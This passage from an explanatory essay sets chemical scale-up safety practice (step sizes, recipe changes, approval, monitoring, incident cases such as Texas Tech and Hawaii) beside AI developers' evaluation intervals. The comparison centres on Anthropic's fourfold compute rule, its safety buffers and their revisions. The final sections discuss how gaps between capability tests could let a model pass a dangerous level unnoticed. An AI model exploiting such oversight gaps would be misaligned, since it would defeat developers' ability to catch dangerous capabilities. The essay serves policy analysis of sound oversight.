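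Even so, tripling the amount at each step is a useful rule of thumb in a laboratory without a calorimeter. Three is close to the square root of ten, so the rule gives about two decision points for every tenfold increase, at amounts that are easy to remember: 100 mg, 300 mg, 1 g, 3 g. That convenience may be why the number caught on, but this is a guess. A chemist can apply the rule without any measurements, and a supervisor can see at once whether someone has broken it. It works best as a default maximum, with a smaller step after a batch that gets warm. Chemists have not shown that three is the right factor for flasks, so their practice is not evidence for any particular evaluation interval in AI training.

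### What has to stay the same

Stanford's rules allow only the quantity of reagents and the size of the equipment to change during a scale-up. A chemist who wants a different solvent, temperature or ratio of ingredients has to test it on a small scale first. Illinois likewise has chemists start again at a small scale after any change in reagents or conditions.

If only the size changes and the batch runs hotter, the chemist knows that size is the reason. If the solvent changed too, either change could be the reason, and the earlier runs are no longer good evidence about the new mixture. Even a substitution that looks minor can be a large change. Mattox and colleagues give the example of replacing sodium borohydride, a weak reducing agent, with lithium aluminium hydride, a far more reactive one. The substitute also affects parts of a molecule that sodium borohydride doesn't, so the swap could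 cause a violent reaction.

A recipe can also change unintentionally. Illinois warns chemists that the concentration in old bottles may have drifted, and that impurities vary between suppliers and even between lots from the same supplier. It recommends a *front-run*, a small test with the new material that the chemist compares with past reactions before using the rest. These changes are more likely to matter in larger batches, which may need more than one bottle.

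The rule also affects which solvent a chemist should choose before the first run. For safer work, Illinois recommends replacing hexanes with heptanes, which boil at a higher temperature and are less toxic, and replacing tetrahydrofuran with a closely related solvent that is less prone to forming explosive peroxides. A chemist who makes these swaps halfway through a series has to go back to the beginning, so it takes less work to choose the solvent for the last batch and use it from the first.

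Nobody can follow the rule completely. Mattox and colleagues call it a fundamental concern that a chemist cannot keep everything constant while enlarging a reaction, since mixing takes longer and may need a different method. Stanford's own advice for larger batches includes changing the type of equipment, with an overhead stirrer replacing the magnetic stir bar and a heating mantle replacing the oil bath. A sensible way to apply the rule is to keep the recipe fixed and change the equipment only where the larger batch needs it.

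KiloMentor would change the equipment at the first enlargement, making that step big enough to bring in all the main changes together, including the reactor's shape and material, the type of stirring and the method of heat exchange. After that, only the amount has to grow. This suits a process chemist whose main risk is losing a batch, but it introduces the most unknowns during a large step. For a hazardous reaction, a more cautious option is to run the last successful amount in the new equipment before increasing it.

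A large reactor often cannot stir a small volume, so KiloMentor suggests adding extra solvent at first and removing the excess from the recipe later. Dilution is a change of recipe under Stanford's rule, but the chemist can follow both the suggestion and the rule by first testing the diluted mixture in the small flask. With less solvent, the reaction can heat the mixture more, so removing the excess needs its own small-scale test.

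KiloMentor also recommends scaling down, or imitating the large batch in small equipment. If adding a reagent will take three hours in the large reactor, the chemist adds it over three hours in the small flask, and does the same for slow transfers and filtrations. This can reveal whether the mixture decomposes during these longer steps. The imitation should include the work-up, when the chemist neutralises the mixture and separates out the product. The University of Minnesota JST's *Scale-up accident* (2016) describes a tenfold step, from 1 g to 10 g, in which no trouble was reported during the reaction itself but pressure built up during the separation.

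### Exempting familiar reactions

Illinois lists three reactions as mundane, including Fischer esterification, in which a chemist heats an organic acid with an alcohol and a little strong acid to make an ester. Yet Stanford's guide links to an incident titled "Detonation during Fischer esterification". The same title appears in *Past LERs*, a list of incident reports from the University of Minnesota's Joint Safety Team (JST). The Minnesota safety alert of December 2020 is very probably about the same event.

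According to the University of Minnesota, the researcher was using a new starting material that partly resembled ones the laboratory had used before but contained a chemical group nobody there had tested in this reaction. Because the laboratory knew the process well, starting small seemed less necessary. The mixture exploded and splashed the researcher with acid. Safety glasses and gloves probably limited the injuries. The university hypothesizes that the product was unstable or reacted with leftover starting material.

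The mistake in this case was in the first amount. The laboratory had never run this particular reaction, so it had no previous batch to multiply, and a threefold limit would not have applied. Chemists run Fischer esterifications routinely, so this one case is not evidence that the reaction is generally dangerous.

Following all of Illinois's rules would probably have caught the danger. The exemption covers only step size, and a new starting material counts as a changed reagent, so the chemist must return to a small scale. But a busy chemist may remember that Fischer esterification is on the mundane list and forget the sentence that follows. A reaction's name describes the bond that forms, and the danger in this accident probably came from the rest of the molecule. An exemption would be safer if it applied to a particular starting material that the laboratory had already run several times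 without trouble, instead of to every reaction with the same name.

### The largest amount

A limit on step size does not limit the final amount, because repeated tripling can reach any quantity. Stanford therefore asks researchers to agree on a maximum scale with the *principal investigator*, the academic who runs the laboratory, and to document the approval. It also gives the example of a research group in its chemistry department that requires extra scrutiny, safety controls and approval above the following amounts. The numbers after "flammable", "physical hazard" and "health hazard" are severity ratings, with 4 the most severe.

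| Condition or material | Extra approval above |
|---|---|
| Pressure in glass equipment | 1.1 atmospheres |
| Pressure in a custom metal reactor | 100 psi (about 7 atmospheres) |
| Total volume | 1 litre |
| Flammable, rated 3 or 4 | 500 ml |
| Flammable, rated 2 | 1 litre |
| Physical hazard, rated 4 | 0.1 g |
| Physical hazard, rated 3 | 0.5 g |
| Health hazard, rated 4 | 0.1 g |
| Health hazard, rated 3 | 50 ml or 50 g |

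Suppose a chemist triples the batch size of a compound at each step. The compound has a molecular weight of 100 and is used at 0.1 mole per litre in a solvent with a flammability rating of 3. The 2.7 g batch needs 270 ml of solvent and no extra approval. The 8.1 g batch needs 810 ml, so it requires extra approval even though each step is threefold. If the compound itself is a physical hazard rated 4, the chemist needs approval much earlier, for the first step from 0.1 to 0.3 g.

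A compound nobody has made before has no rating, so the chemist has to estimate one from its structure. A mistake can be serious, because the permitted amount is 500 times larger at health rating 3 than at 4. Stanford recommends particular care with peroxides, strained rings and molecules with fewer than three carbon atoms for each nitrogen atom. The diazirine that Reidy's colleague wanted to scale up has a three-membered ring and as many nitrogens as carbons, so it would belong to two of these groups. Giving it the highest physical rating until someone tests it would put the 100 mg starting batch at the limit.

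Chemists also need to limit the total amount in the room. Texas Tech University's *Failure to Properly Clean Equipment Allows for Buildup of Energetic Materials* describes a written limit of 10 to 20 mg per batch for grinding an energetic powder. In 2018 a student who needed 2 g, or 100 to 200 such batches, was injured when material detonated during grinding. Residue had built up on the equipment. The Molecular Foundry has a milder version of this problem in its microscopy laboratory, where an experiment may use a droplet of 1 to 5 nanolitres but scientists often bring up to about 100 ml of the solution.

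### Writing the limits down

The Foundry's form turns these choices into ranges. The first two columns below are the sample entries from Mattox and colleagues, and the third adds examples of changes that would trigger reevaluation.

| Condition | Allowed range | Change that would need a new discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 150–250 °C | Heating to 270 °C |
| Inert gas | Argon or nitrogen | Running the reaction in air |
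| Reaction time | 10 minutes to 3 hours | Leaving it overnight |
| Sodium borohydride | 0.5–2.0 g | Using 2.5 g, or a different hydride |

There should be a reason for both the lower and upper limits of a range. Sodium borohydride decomposes and releases all its hydrogen at 534 °C, so a maximum of 250 °C leaves a wide margin. Water is a greater concern because it can react with one mole of borohydride to release up to four moles of hydrogen. At room temperature and pressure, 0.5 g of borohydride could produce about 1.3 litres of gas, and 2.0 g about 5.2 litres. Whoever approves the range should therefore check that the equipment can vent 5.2 litres, even if the researcher plans to start with 0.5 g.

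Going from the bottom of that range to the top is a fourfold increase, which would break Stanford's rule if the researcher enlarged the whole reaction by the same factor. At the Foundry, scale is a separate trigger, so the range for one ingredient shouldn't serve as permission to enlarge the batch, though a researcher might well read it that way. A second sample table by Mattox and colleagues lists the same chemical at 1 mg to 2 g, a 2,000-fold range. These tables are only illustrations, but they show that a range limits the worst case without limiting the size of a step. A form for a scale series needs both a maximum amount and a maximum factor of increase over the last successful batch.

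The Foundry often moves the section on triggers to the top of the form so that nobody overlooks the limits, although the researcher fills it in last. For a scale series, the entry could also include a condition based on the previous batch, such as no further scale-up if the mixture ran more than 2 K above the bath temperature.

### Who approves

A stop point needs a named person to make the decision, and only Stanford and the Foundry specify one. The other universities leave that choice to the laboratory. Stanford requires the principal investigator's approval before scale-up begins and a fresh risk assessment after each increase. At the Foundry, the researcher assesses the hazards of the proposed change and the supervisor decides whether to authorise it. Wesleyan tells the worker to pause, evaluate the change and proceed cautiously, which leaves the decision with the person who wanted the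 larger batch. Illinois has chemists fill in a risk assessment for first-time or potentially dangerous reactions and follow its steps until they are confident that the reaction is safe, but it doesn't specify who else has to agree.

An American laboratory can fill the gap through its *chemical hygiene plan*, the written programme that protects its workers from hazardous chemicals. According to *Creating & Maintaining An Effective Chemical Hygiene Plan* (2018), the plan should summarise which activities need approval from the employer, or someone the employer designates, before they start. A laboratory could add to that summary any batch more than three times the size of the last approved one, and name the person who approves it and a deputy to cover absences.

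## Running a step and deciding whether to go on

Once someone has approved the next batch, the chemist has to run it in a way that shows whether it behaves as expected from the smaller batches. Mattox and colleagues expect researchers to notice when a reaction behaves differently from what they anticipated, which is hard to do honestly unless they wrote down their prediction beforehand. In the worked example, a batch that ran 1.6 K above its bath leads the chemist to expect about 2.6 K after the next threefold step. The loss of wall area per millilitre alone would give 2.3 K, and the rest comes from the warmer mixture reacting faster. A reading of 4 K would therefore need an explanation, but a chemist who had not recorded the 2.6 K prediction could easily dismiss it as a slightly warm flask.

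### Watching the reaction

Before chemists start a reaction, the University of Illinois asks them to warn people working nearby, have a way to cool the flask, and stand the heater on a lab jack, an adjustable platform that lets them lower it away from the flask quickly. The flask should hold at least twice the volume of everything that will go into it, including the quench. For example, a 2.7 g batch in 270 ml of solvent that later needs 150 ml of quenching solution requires a flask of at least 840 ml, which in practice means a one-litre flask. A 500 ml flask would hold the reaction comfortably but would be 84% full by the end of the quench.

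The chemist should also decide in advance what to do if something goes wrong. About three years before the Texas Tech accident, a student in the same research groups had a reaction that began to give off nitrogen with loud bangs. The Chemical Safety Board reports that another student suggested taking the flask out of its ice bath. The banging got worse, and the first student fled. The lesson reported to the Board was that students should stay at the scene to inform emergency responders. A written plan for that reaction would have been more useful than the other student's suggestion.

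During the run, the most important reading is the temperature inside the mixture, which Illinois warns can differ significantly from the bath temperature. A probe in a hot or cold spot gives a poor idea of the mixture's average temperature. The table lists what else to watch for.

| What the chemist notices | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| The temperature climbs while the rate of addition is steady | The reaction is producing heat faster than the flask loses it |
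| The temperature falls while addition continues | The reaction has slowed, and unreacted material is building up |
| Bubbling suddenly speeds up | The reaction is accelerating or a side reaction has begun, and pressure may follow |
| Bubbling stops before all the reactant is in | The reaction has stalled |
| The mixture thickens | Stirring and cooling are getting weaker, and the probe is less reliable |
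| The colour differs from earlier runs at the same point | An impurity, a missing ingredient or a side reaction |

In each case, the chemist should first stop adding reactant. Illinois tells chemists never to add more while the reaction is away from its optimal temperature, whether too hot or too cold.

A larger batch also needs a slower addition because it has less wall area per millilitre. After a threefold step, the chemist has to extend a 30-minute addition to about 43 minutes to keep the same heat flow through each square centimetre of wall, or longer if the larger flask mixes less well.

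The notebook should let someone else repeat the run. Illinois asks for the purity and manufacturer of each material, any worrying event or induction period, and why a particular technique matters. For a scale series, recording the time, both temperatures and the amount added so far at regular intervals helps the chemist compare two batches at the same point. Texas Tech's notebooks would not have allowed this comparison. The Chemical Safety Board found that they had no dates and did not always give the amounts of reactants, so its investigators had to reconstruct the events mainly from interviews.

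### Adding a reactant in portions

A chemist can also divide a single run into stages by adding one reactant a little at a time. This is most useful for reactions that may have an induction period. Illinois gives nitrations, free-radical reactions and making Grignard reagents from magnesium metal as examples. It advises keeping cooling ready throughout, adding 5–10% of the reactant and watching for the reaction to start. If it starts, the chemist carefully adds the rest. If it doesn't, the chemist adds another 5–10% and watches again.

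Once the reaction starts, closing the tap no longer helps if reactant has already collected in the flask during the quiet phase. The more reactant there is, the faster the reaction runs and the hotter the mixture can get.

Suppose the full amount of reactant could warm the mixture by 150 K if no heat escaped, about as much as in the peroxide experiment. The chemist works at 25 °C in a solvent that boils at 66 °C. If we ignore small changes in volume, the unreacted material could have the following effects.

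| Share of the reactant in the flask, unreacted | Possible temperature rise | Result, starting from 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 K | 32.5 °C |
| 10% | 15 K | 40 °C |
| 20% | 30 K | 55 °C |
| 30% | 45 K | The solvent boils |
| 100% | 150 K | The solvent boils violently |

The Illinois procedure does not limit how many portions a chemist may add to a reaction that hasn't started. If the reaction never started, a chemist following the procedure literally would add all the reactant in ten to twenty portions. Illinois clearly doesn't intend this, since it also warns that each addition makes a runaway more likely, but a chemist could still do it. A stop point for unreacted material would prevent this. To set it, the chemist divides the acceptable temperature rise by the rise the full amount of reactant could cause. With a 10 K margin below the boiling point, the acceptable rise is 31 K, and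 the full amount could cause a rise of 150 K, so the limit is 21% of the reactant. The chemist may therefore add at most two 10% portions before the reaction starts.

If the reaction still hasn't started at that limit, heating the flask to start it is the worst choice, because all the accumulated reactant would then react at a higher temperature. It is safer to keep the flask cool, destroy the reactant by a method tested beforehand, and find out on a smaller scale why the reaction didn't start. Old reagent or a trace of water may be the cause.

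The same danger can arise after a normal start. A chemist who sees the temperature rising may cool the flask too much, which slows the reaction while reactant is still being added. Leaving out an ingredient can have a similar effect. Hendershot and Ness describe a pilot plant where operators fed chlorine into a reactor, but someone had forgotten to add the organic compound it was meant to react with. The solvent reacted only slowly with chlorine, so chlorine collected in the space above the liquid, mixed with solvent vapour and ignited. The pressure burst the reactor's safety disk. In normal operation that space held little or no chlorine, so chlorine there would have been an early sign that the reaction was not taking place.

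Adding the reactant in portions also limits how much material is at risk at the start of a larger batch. In a 10 g run, the first 10% is 1 g, slightly more than the whole of an earlier 0.9 g batch. The chemist sees how the large flask behaves with a familiar amount of reactant, although the flask contains much more solvent to absorb the heat.

### The decision after the run

Once the product is in a bottle, Mattox and colleagues ask researchers to check that they made the right product, note any hazards, expected or not, and decide what to change before repeating the reaction. In a scale series, researchers then have four options.

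| Decision | What calls for it |
|---|---|
| Go on to the next size | The run matched the prediction, stayed within every limit, and gave the right product in the usual yield, with no trouble in the work-up |
| Repeat at the same size | The run was harmless but the result is unclear, for example because the temperature probe slipped |
| Go back to a smaller size | A material or condition has changed or needs to change, or the reaction did something nobody can explain |
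| Abandon the scale series | Standard methods cannot control the heat, the material turns out to be explosive, or the next batch could not stay within its limits |

If the observations point to different decisions, the chemist should choose the more cautious one. Suppose the temperature was normal but the yield fell from 80% to 60%. In a batch that could have given at most 2.7 g, that drop is about half a gram of product. The missing material either stayed unreacted or turned into something else, and the chemist should identify it before tripling the batch, because a by-product that is harmless in milligrams may be harmful in grams.

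Repeating a run takes little effort and might give a better result, but it makes sense only if the first run did not endanger anyone, since a flask that nearly boiled over may boil over next time. The chemist also has to count every run, because repeating until one passes would defeat the purpose of the stop point. If two batches of the same size peak at 1.5 K and 3 K above the bath, the decision should rest on the 3 K reading unless that reading has a known fault.

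After an unexplained event, the chemist should return to a smaller batch, because finding the cause may require making the event happen again. A smaller batch is also the right choice when the chemist knows the remedy. Adding solvent may keep a reaction from overheating, for example, but the diluted mixture is a new recipe and has to be tested on a small scale first.

A chemist who abandons the series can sometimes still make the compound in smaller batches. If 2.7 g is the largest safe amount, four batches can provide 10 g. But this increases the total handling, which can itself be hazardous with an explosive material, as in the separate 2018 grinding accident at Texas Tech, where residue had built up on the equipment.

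### How the practice fails

A laboratory can work in small steps with written limits and still lose the protection they should give. Most of these failures leave signs in the notebook that a supervisor can look for.

A skipped step is the easiest problem to find, because dividing each batch size by the previous one reveals it. The 2010 accident at Texas Tech followed a jump of about 33-fold from the largest earlier batch, not the hundredfold jump from 100 mg to 10 g that people often describe. The Chemical Safety Board notes that the 10 g is an estimate, because nobody weighed the product. The reaction caused no reported trouble. The senior student then moved about half the product, some 5 g according to the Board's presentation slides *Texas Tech Laboratory Explosion*, into a mortar. He added hexane, gently broke up the clumps, took off his goggles and walked away. The product detonated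 when he came back to stir it again. If the students had first stopped to decide on a 900 mg batch, someone might have asked whether hexane would still protect them with more material in the mortar.

If the recipe changes along with the size, consecutive entries differ in two or more ways. The blending plant made this mistake, despite a formal review, when it moved to a new tank and raised the temperature by 35 °C. Hendershot and Ness add that the old temperature may already have been too close to the decomposition temperature, although the plant had run for years without an incident.

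The change can also be an accident. In another of their cases, someone left out the sodium hydroxide, or added far too little, in a laboratory oxidation with hydrogen peroxide. The mixture reacted much faster than usual and burst the reactor, but nobody was hurt because it was in a fume hood. A simple exercise, which Hendershot and Ness call a *chemistry hazard analysis*, is to write down the intended reaction and ask of each ingredient what would happen with none of it, less, more, or something else as well. Asking "no sodium hydroxide?" would have revealed the danger beforehand, provided that someone who knew the chemistry was there to answer.

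People can also see a warning and explain it away. The notebook then shows an unexplained event and the next run, with no investigation between them. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety's *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016) describes a severe case in a research group that grew bacteria on a mixture of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. After storing the gas in a 1-gallon vessel for about eight months, the group added a 13-gallon tank without a documented risk analysis. On 15 March 2016, a postdoctoral researcher pressed the power button on the small vessel's pressure gauge and heard a crack. The culture dishes inside were singed and broken. Her supervisor strongly advised her not to use that vessel again.

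The next day she filled the large tank, which had the same model of gauge, and pressed the button. The tank exploded, and she lost an arm. AIChE (2016) reports that the explosion was about as powerful as 70 g of TNT. Based on volume and pressure, the tank held roughly 30 to 40 times as much gas as the small vessel normally did.

The supervisor's advice dealt with one vessel, but the tank had the same kind of gas mixture and gauge. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety concluded that the first ignition should have led to a shutdown and an investigation of all the procedures. The researchers did not need to know the cause to do that. *Static electricity caused Hawaii lab explosion* (Bussewitz, 2016) reported that officials first suspected a faulty gauge and that investigators later decided static electricity was more likely. Either explanation would have been a reason to leave the tank empty.

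The tank's record may have been falsely reassuring. The researcher had filled it ten times without an explosion before the fatal flaw in the arrangement became apparent. If each fill had a 26% chance of an explosion, ten safe fills in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

Some hazards appear only in the work-up, after many chemists have stopped taking readings, so a record of the reaction can look perfect and still miss them. If 5% of a reactive ingredient is left over, a 100 mg charge leaves 5 mg to destroy, but a 10 g charge leaves 500 mg. Illinois tells chemists to let the mixture cool fully before quenching it. When they evaporate more than a litre of a solvent that forms explosive peroxides, they should test for peroxides once 10–20% of the volume remains. By then, any peroxides left behind are five to ten times as concentrated. The log should therefore continue until the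 product is pure and the waste is in its container.

The hardest failure to spot is when someone raises a limit that restricts their own work. Suppose the limit is 2 K above the bath, a batch reaches 2.4 K above it, and the chemist raises the limit to 3 K because the reaction seemed to be under control. This is a failure because the chemist chose the new limit after seeing the result and wants to run the next batch. That holds even though 3 K might be defensible, since the heat balance in the worked example allows up to 3.5 K. A supervisor can find such cases by comparing the date of each change with the date of the run before it and checking for new measurements between the two.

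Lowering a limit carries less risk than raising it. After the Texas Tech accident, a safety board for the whole research programme recommended a maximum of 500 mg. According to the Chemical Safety Board, this followed US Navy guidelines, under which that amount can injure someone but not permanently. The two professors considered even that too much, so they chose 50 mg. A sensible rule is that anyone may lower a limit at once, but raising it takes new data and someone else's approval, as the Foundry's form requires.

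### Whether small steps reduce accidents

No study appears to compare accident rates after small and large steps. Illinois says that scale-ups cause a number of accidents every year, but gives no figure. By the time it reported on Texas Tech, the Chemical Safety Board had gathered preliminary information on 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001, including some unrelated to scale. It noted that the United States had no national system for reporting such incidents.

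Information about ordinary practice is also limited. For *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories* (2022), Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues sent a survey to about 150 heads of university laboratories and received 31 responses, five of them largely incomplete. About 70% of the academic respondents used a standard safety review for new or modified set-ups, and about half knew of an incident database in their department. Ezenwa and colleagues acknowledge that people who care about safety are more likely to answer such a survey and may describe their habits favourably, so the true shares may well be lower.

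Accident reports cannot fill this gap, because they leave out the runs that went well. Suppose nine out of ten scale-up accidents followed a step of tenfold or more. If nine out of ten of all scale-up steps were also that large, large and smaller steps would be equally risky. Comparing their risks requires a count of all steps by size, which nobody has made.

Even with a count, a fair comparison would be hard. Going from 100 mg to 10 g takes five runs with threefold steps but only one with a hundredfold step. If every run were equally likely to go wrong, the chemist taking small steps would have about five times as many accidents, though most would involve less material. A fair study would therefore compare whole series and weigh accidents by severity. If one run in 10,000 injured someone and small steps halved that rate, the study would also need nearly half a million runs of each kind for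 a good chance of detecting the difference.

Accident investigations are more reliable about how a failure happened and which decisions nobody made than about what smaller steps would have changed. At Texas Tech, a first threefold step from 300 mg would have reached 900 mg, above the 500 mg maximum that the safety board later recommended. The compound detonated while the student was handling it, so the flask's wall area didn't matter. A strict maximum amount would probably have protected him better than a rule about step size.

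The best support for small steps comes from physics. The heat balance explains why a reaction can suddenly run away in a larger flask, and in the peroxide experiment this happened in a classroom after the scale was only doubled. This is good evidence that chemists should watch a reaction's heat as they scale it up, and that a large step can make them miss a warning they would otherwise have seen. It is weaker evidence about gas and work-up hazards, and it offers little evidence about explosives.

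Laboratories could collect better data with little effort by recording the scale factor, the highest temperature and the decision that followed for every scale-up. Near misses should be more common than injuries, so laboratories could detect a difference between small and large steps much sooner from a shared log of near misses. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that Texas Tech create a system for reporting incidents and near misses, partly to measure its progress on safety. Such a system would also need to include runs in which nothing went wrong to allow a comparison of step sizes.

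## Evaluation intervals in AI training

AI developers, like chemists planning a scale series, must decide how far to go before stopping to test. They can train separate models, each with more compute than the last, and test each before starting the next, which closely resembles a scale series. Or they can begin the full-sized training run straight away and test checkpoints along the way, which is more like adding a reactant in portions. A developer who tests an early checkpoint is already training the full-sized network, though on only part of its data so far, just as a chemist who has added the first 10% of a reactant is already working in the large flask.

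### What each kind of staging costs

Separate runs use extra compute. If the last run uses C and each run is r times as large as the one before, the earlier runs use C/r, C/r², C/r³ and so on. However long the series, they add up to less than C/(r − 1). This limit is half of the last run's compute with threefold steps, a third with fourfold steps and a ninth with tenfold steps. If the compute for the last run costs $300 million, threefold staging adds at most $150 million and fourfold staging at most $100 million. A chemist can often recover part of the extra cost of staging by pooling the small batches. A developer can't merge small models into a large one, though a small model may be worth selling.

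These shares assume that each step comes entirely from more computation. If better algorithms supply a factor of two in every fourfold step of effective compute, computation only doubles from run to run, and the earlier runs together use almost as much computation as the last one.

Testing within a single run avoids the earlier runs, so its main drawback is the time it takes. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a steady rate and ends with 100 times the effective compute of the last model the developer tested. The table shows the days when tests would be due, alongside the resources needed for separate runs with the same factor.

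| Factor | Most that earlier separate runs can cost | Tests due in a hundredfold increase | Days on which they fall in a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 100% of the last run | 6 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 |
| Threefold | 50% | 4 | 3, 9, 27, 81 |
| Fourfold | 33% | 3 | 4, 16, 64 |
| Sixfold | 20% | 2 | 6, 36 |
| Tenfold | 11% | 2 | 10, 100 |

At a fourfold interval, two of the three tests come in the first 16 days, and then 48 days pass without one. Nearly half of the training happens in that gap. If the developer pauses training for 30 days for each test, the run lasts 190 days instead of 100.

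Training is easy to stop because a saved checkpoint doesn't change, whereas a chemist can't set aside a half-finished reaction and expect it to stay the same. A developer can also avoid the delay by testing a copy while the original continues training, but the results will then apply to an earlier version of the model. A chemist has a similar problem when adding more reactant before the first portion has visibly reacted.

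### Anthropic's fourfold rule

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, which it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through a training run, and also every three months. The three-month limit was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools, which can make a model more capable without much additional training.

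The interval was meant to limit overshoot. As Anthropic explains, developers train models in discrete sizes, testing one partway through takes effort, and serious tests are slow because they will probably require fine-tuning the model first. A model could therefore pass a dangerous level before anybody knew. The policy explains why there should be a regular interval, but not why it should be fourfold. Four, much like the chemists' three, is a reasonable number that nobody has derived. The policy does suggest that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling.

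To apply the rule, a developer has to measure effective compute, which itself requires testing the model. Anthropic proposed tracking how a model's performance improves, for example at predicting text it has not seen. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives a more exact definition, under which effective compute has grown by a factor of K if a newly pre-trained model performs as well on relevant tasks as the older model would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic called the measurement an open research problem and reserved the right to replace it.

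A fourfold step in training is less precisely defined than a threefold step in a chemical reaction, because effective compute combines size and recipe in one number. Under the Stanford and Illinois guidance, a chemist who changes the recipe goes back to a small amount. In training, a model four times as large with the same methods and a model of the same size with much better methods can both count as a fourfold step, even though the second uses an entirely new recipe at full scale.

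A checkpoint also imperfectly represents the finished model. Anthropic noted that a checkpoint may lack abilities because it hasn't gone through every fine-tuning stage, and that performance may not rise evenly with compute mid-run. The company therefore committed to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them. The days in the table above are approximate for the same reason.

Before each run, staff would forecast the model's capabilities, including how likely it was to reach the next level of danger. These forecasts correspond to the chemist's written temperature prediction, but Anthropic used them only to inform its executives and board, and a wrong forecast did not by itself trigger a stop.

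A test that showed warning signs did. Anthropic had defined a series of safety levels, each with its own required protections, and the next decision depended on whether the protections for the next level were ready:

| What Anthropic found after a warning | What the 2023 policy required |
|---|---|
| Protections for the next level were ready | Activate them, then continue training |
| Protections were not ready, and the model was close to the next level | Pause until the company had defined that level and put its protections against theft in place |
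| Protections were not ready, but the test had been too strict | Write new tests and update the policy, then continue |
| The model had already passed the next level | Lock down access to its weights at once, and decide whether to delete them |

The third row deserves the most attention because a developer that declares its own test too strict is in the same position as a chemist who raises a temperature limit after a batch has exceeded it. Anthropic required a thorough analysis before reaching that conclusion and board approval before changing the policy. These requirements provide the new data and the second person that a laboratory should ask for, although the board is part of the same company.

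### Why the buffer had to exceed the interval

Under the 2023 rule, Anthropic also designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning and the danger. It called this gap a safety buffer and deliberately made it larger than the fourfold interval between evaluations.

If the level that triggers a warning is set at 1, the danger begins at 6. In the worst case, a model scores just below 1 and triggers no warning, and training continues without another test until the interval ends.

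| Interval | Model's level at the next test, at worst | Growth still possible before the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2 | Threefold |
| Fourfold | 4 | 1.5-fold |
| Sixfold | 6 | None |
| Eightfold | 8 | The model is already past it |

If the buffer is no larger than the interval, a model can go from a clean result to a dangerous level between two tests. A larger buffer leaves time to finish the test, and Anthropic said it chose one so that training could continue safely in the meantime.

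The excess was small, however, so if training continues during a test, the model may grow by only half before the result is due. In the 100-day run, the test that begins on day 4 must finish by day 6, the one on day 16 by day 24, and the one on day 64 by day 96. Anthropic later wrote that a full round of testing and the decision after it should ideally take no more than about a month. Only the last of the three tests could take that long without a pause in training. A twofold interval would double the number of tests but allow more time for each. The test that begins on day 16 would have until day 48.

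These are worst cases, since a checkpoint will rarely have fallen just short of triggering the warning. But the 1.5-fold margin must also cover any improvement in fine-tuning or tools during the test.

The temperature limit a chemist sets before a threefold scale-up is a similar buffer, but the chemist can calculate it from the heat balance and use a thermometer to see how close the current batch is to it. Nobody has an equation for calculating from a test score how much more training would make a model dangerous.

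Anthropic removed the sixfold figure in October 2024 for essentially this reason. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer confidently. The company instead asked for informal estimates of how more training and research would change the results. Under version 2.2, staff forecast at each round of full testing how likely the scores are to improve before the next round.

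The sixfold figure was arguably more exact than the evidence allowed. But whether or not a policy states a buffer, if tests come at fourfold intervals, a warning that arrives less than fourfold before the danger can come too late. A developer that doesn't know the size of its buffer could have kept the requirement and shortened the interval, as a careful chemist does when a batch runs warmer than expected. Anthropic kept a limited version of this option. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could restrict further training to less than fourfold until the stronger protections were ready.

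### From three months to six

The October 2024 revision, version 2.0, kept the fourfold interval and extended the other limit from three months to six. According to the changelog, Anthropic found that testing every three months forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and over improving their methods. This trade-off is real, because a test that misses a dangerous ability gives false reassurance however often the company repeats it. But it concerns the testers' workload and doesn't establish that models change little enough in six months for the longer gap to be safe.

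The revised rule also divided testing into two stages. Anthropic would first use automated tests to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard after a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements, and it then needed a new comprehensive assessment. Other models needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

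Wesleyan University's rule for laboratories doesn't specify which earlier batch to compare a new one with. Anthropic avoids this gap by measuring gains from the last full assessment. Three successive twofold gains would count as an eightfold gain, and a new assessment would be due after the second, when the total reached fourfold.

The six-month limit used calendar time because, as Anthropic acknowledged, it had no metric for how much these later improvements added. The lack of such a metric was a growing weakness in any rule based on compute. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reports that advances in reasoning allowed the company to improve its models more frequently, sometimes without major new training runs. Six months of such work might add a little capability or a great deal, and measuring effective compute during pre-training would not detect the gain.

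Version 2.2 also set a limit that did not depend on the evaluation interval. If Anthropic found that a model needed stronger security than it had, the company would not train another model of equal or greater capability, measured by effective compute, until that security was in place. A new run that reached the earlier model's effective compute would have to pause. This limit resembled a maximum quantity in a chemical scale-up, which applies however small the steps are.

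### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, replaced most of this. In that version and in version 3.4, effective 8 July, the fourfold interval appears only in the changelog. The remaining interval is based on time. Every three to six months, Anthropic commits to publish a Risk Report describing its models' dangers, its protections and its reasons for going ahead.

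| Version | Compute interval | Time interval | What falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Fourfold, including partway through a run | Three months | Capability tests, with a sixfold buffer |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Fourfold since the last comprehensive assessment | Six months | A comprehensive assessment, with no fixed buffer |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | None | Three to six months | A published Risk Report |

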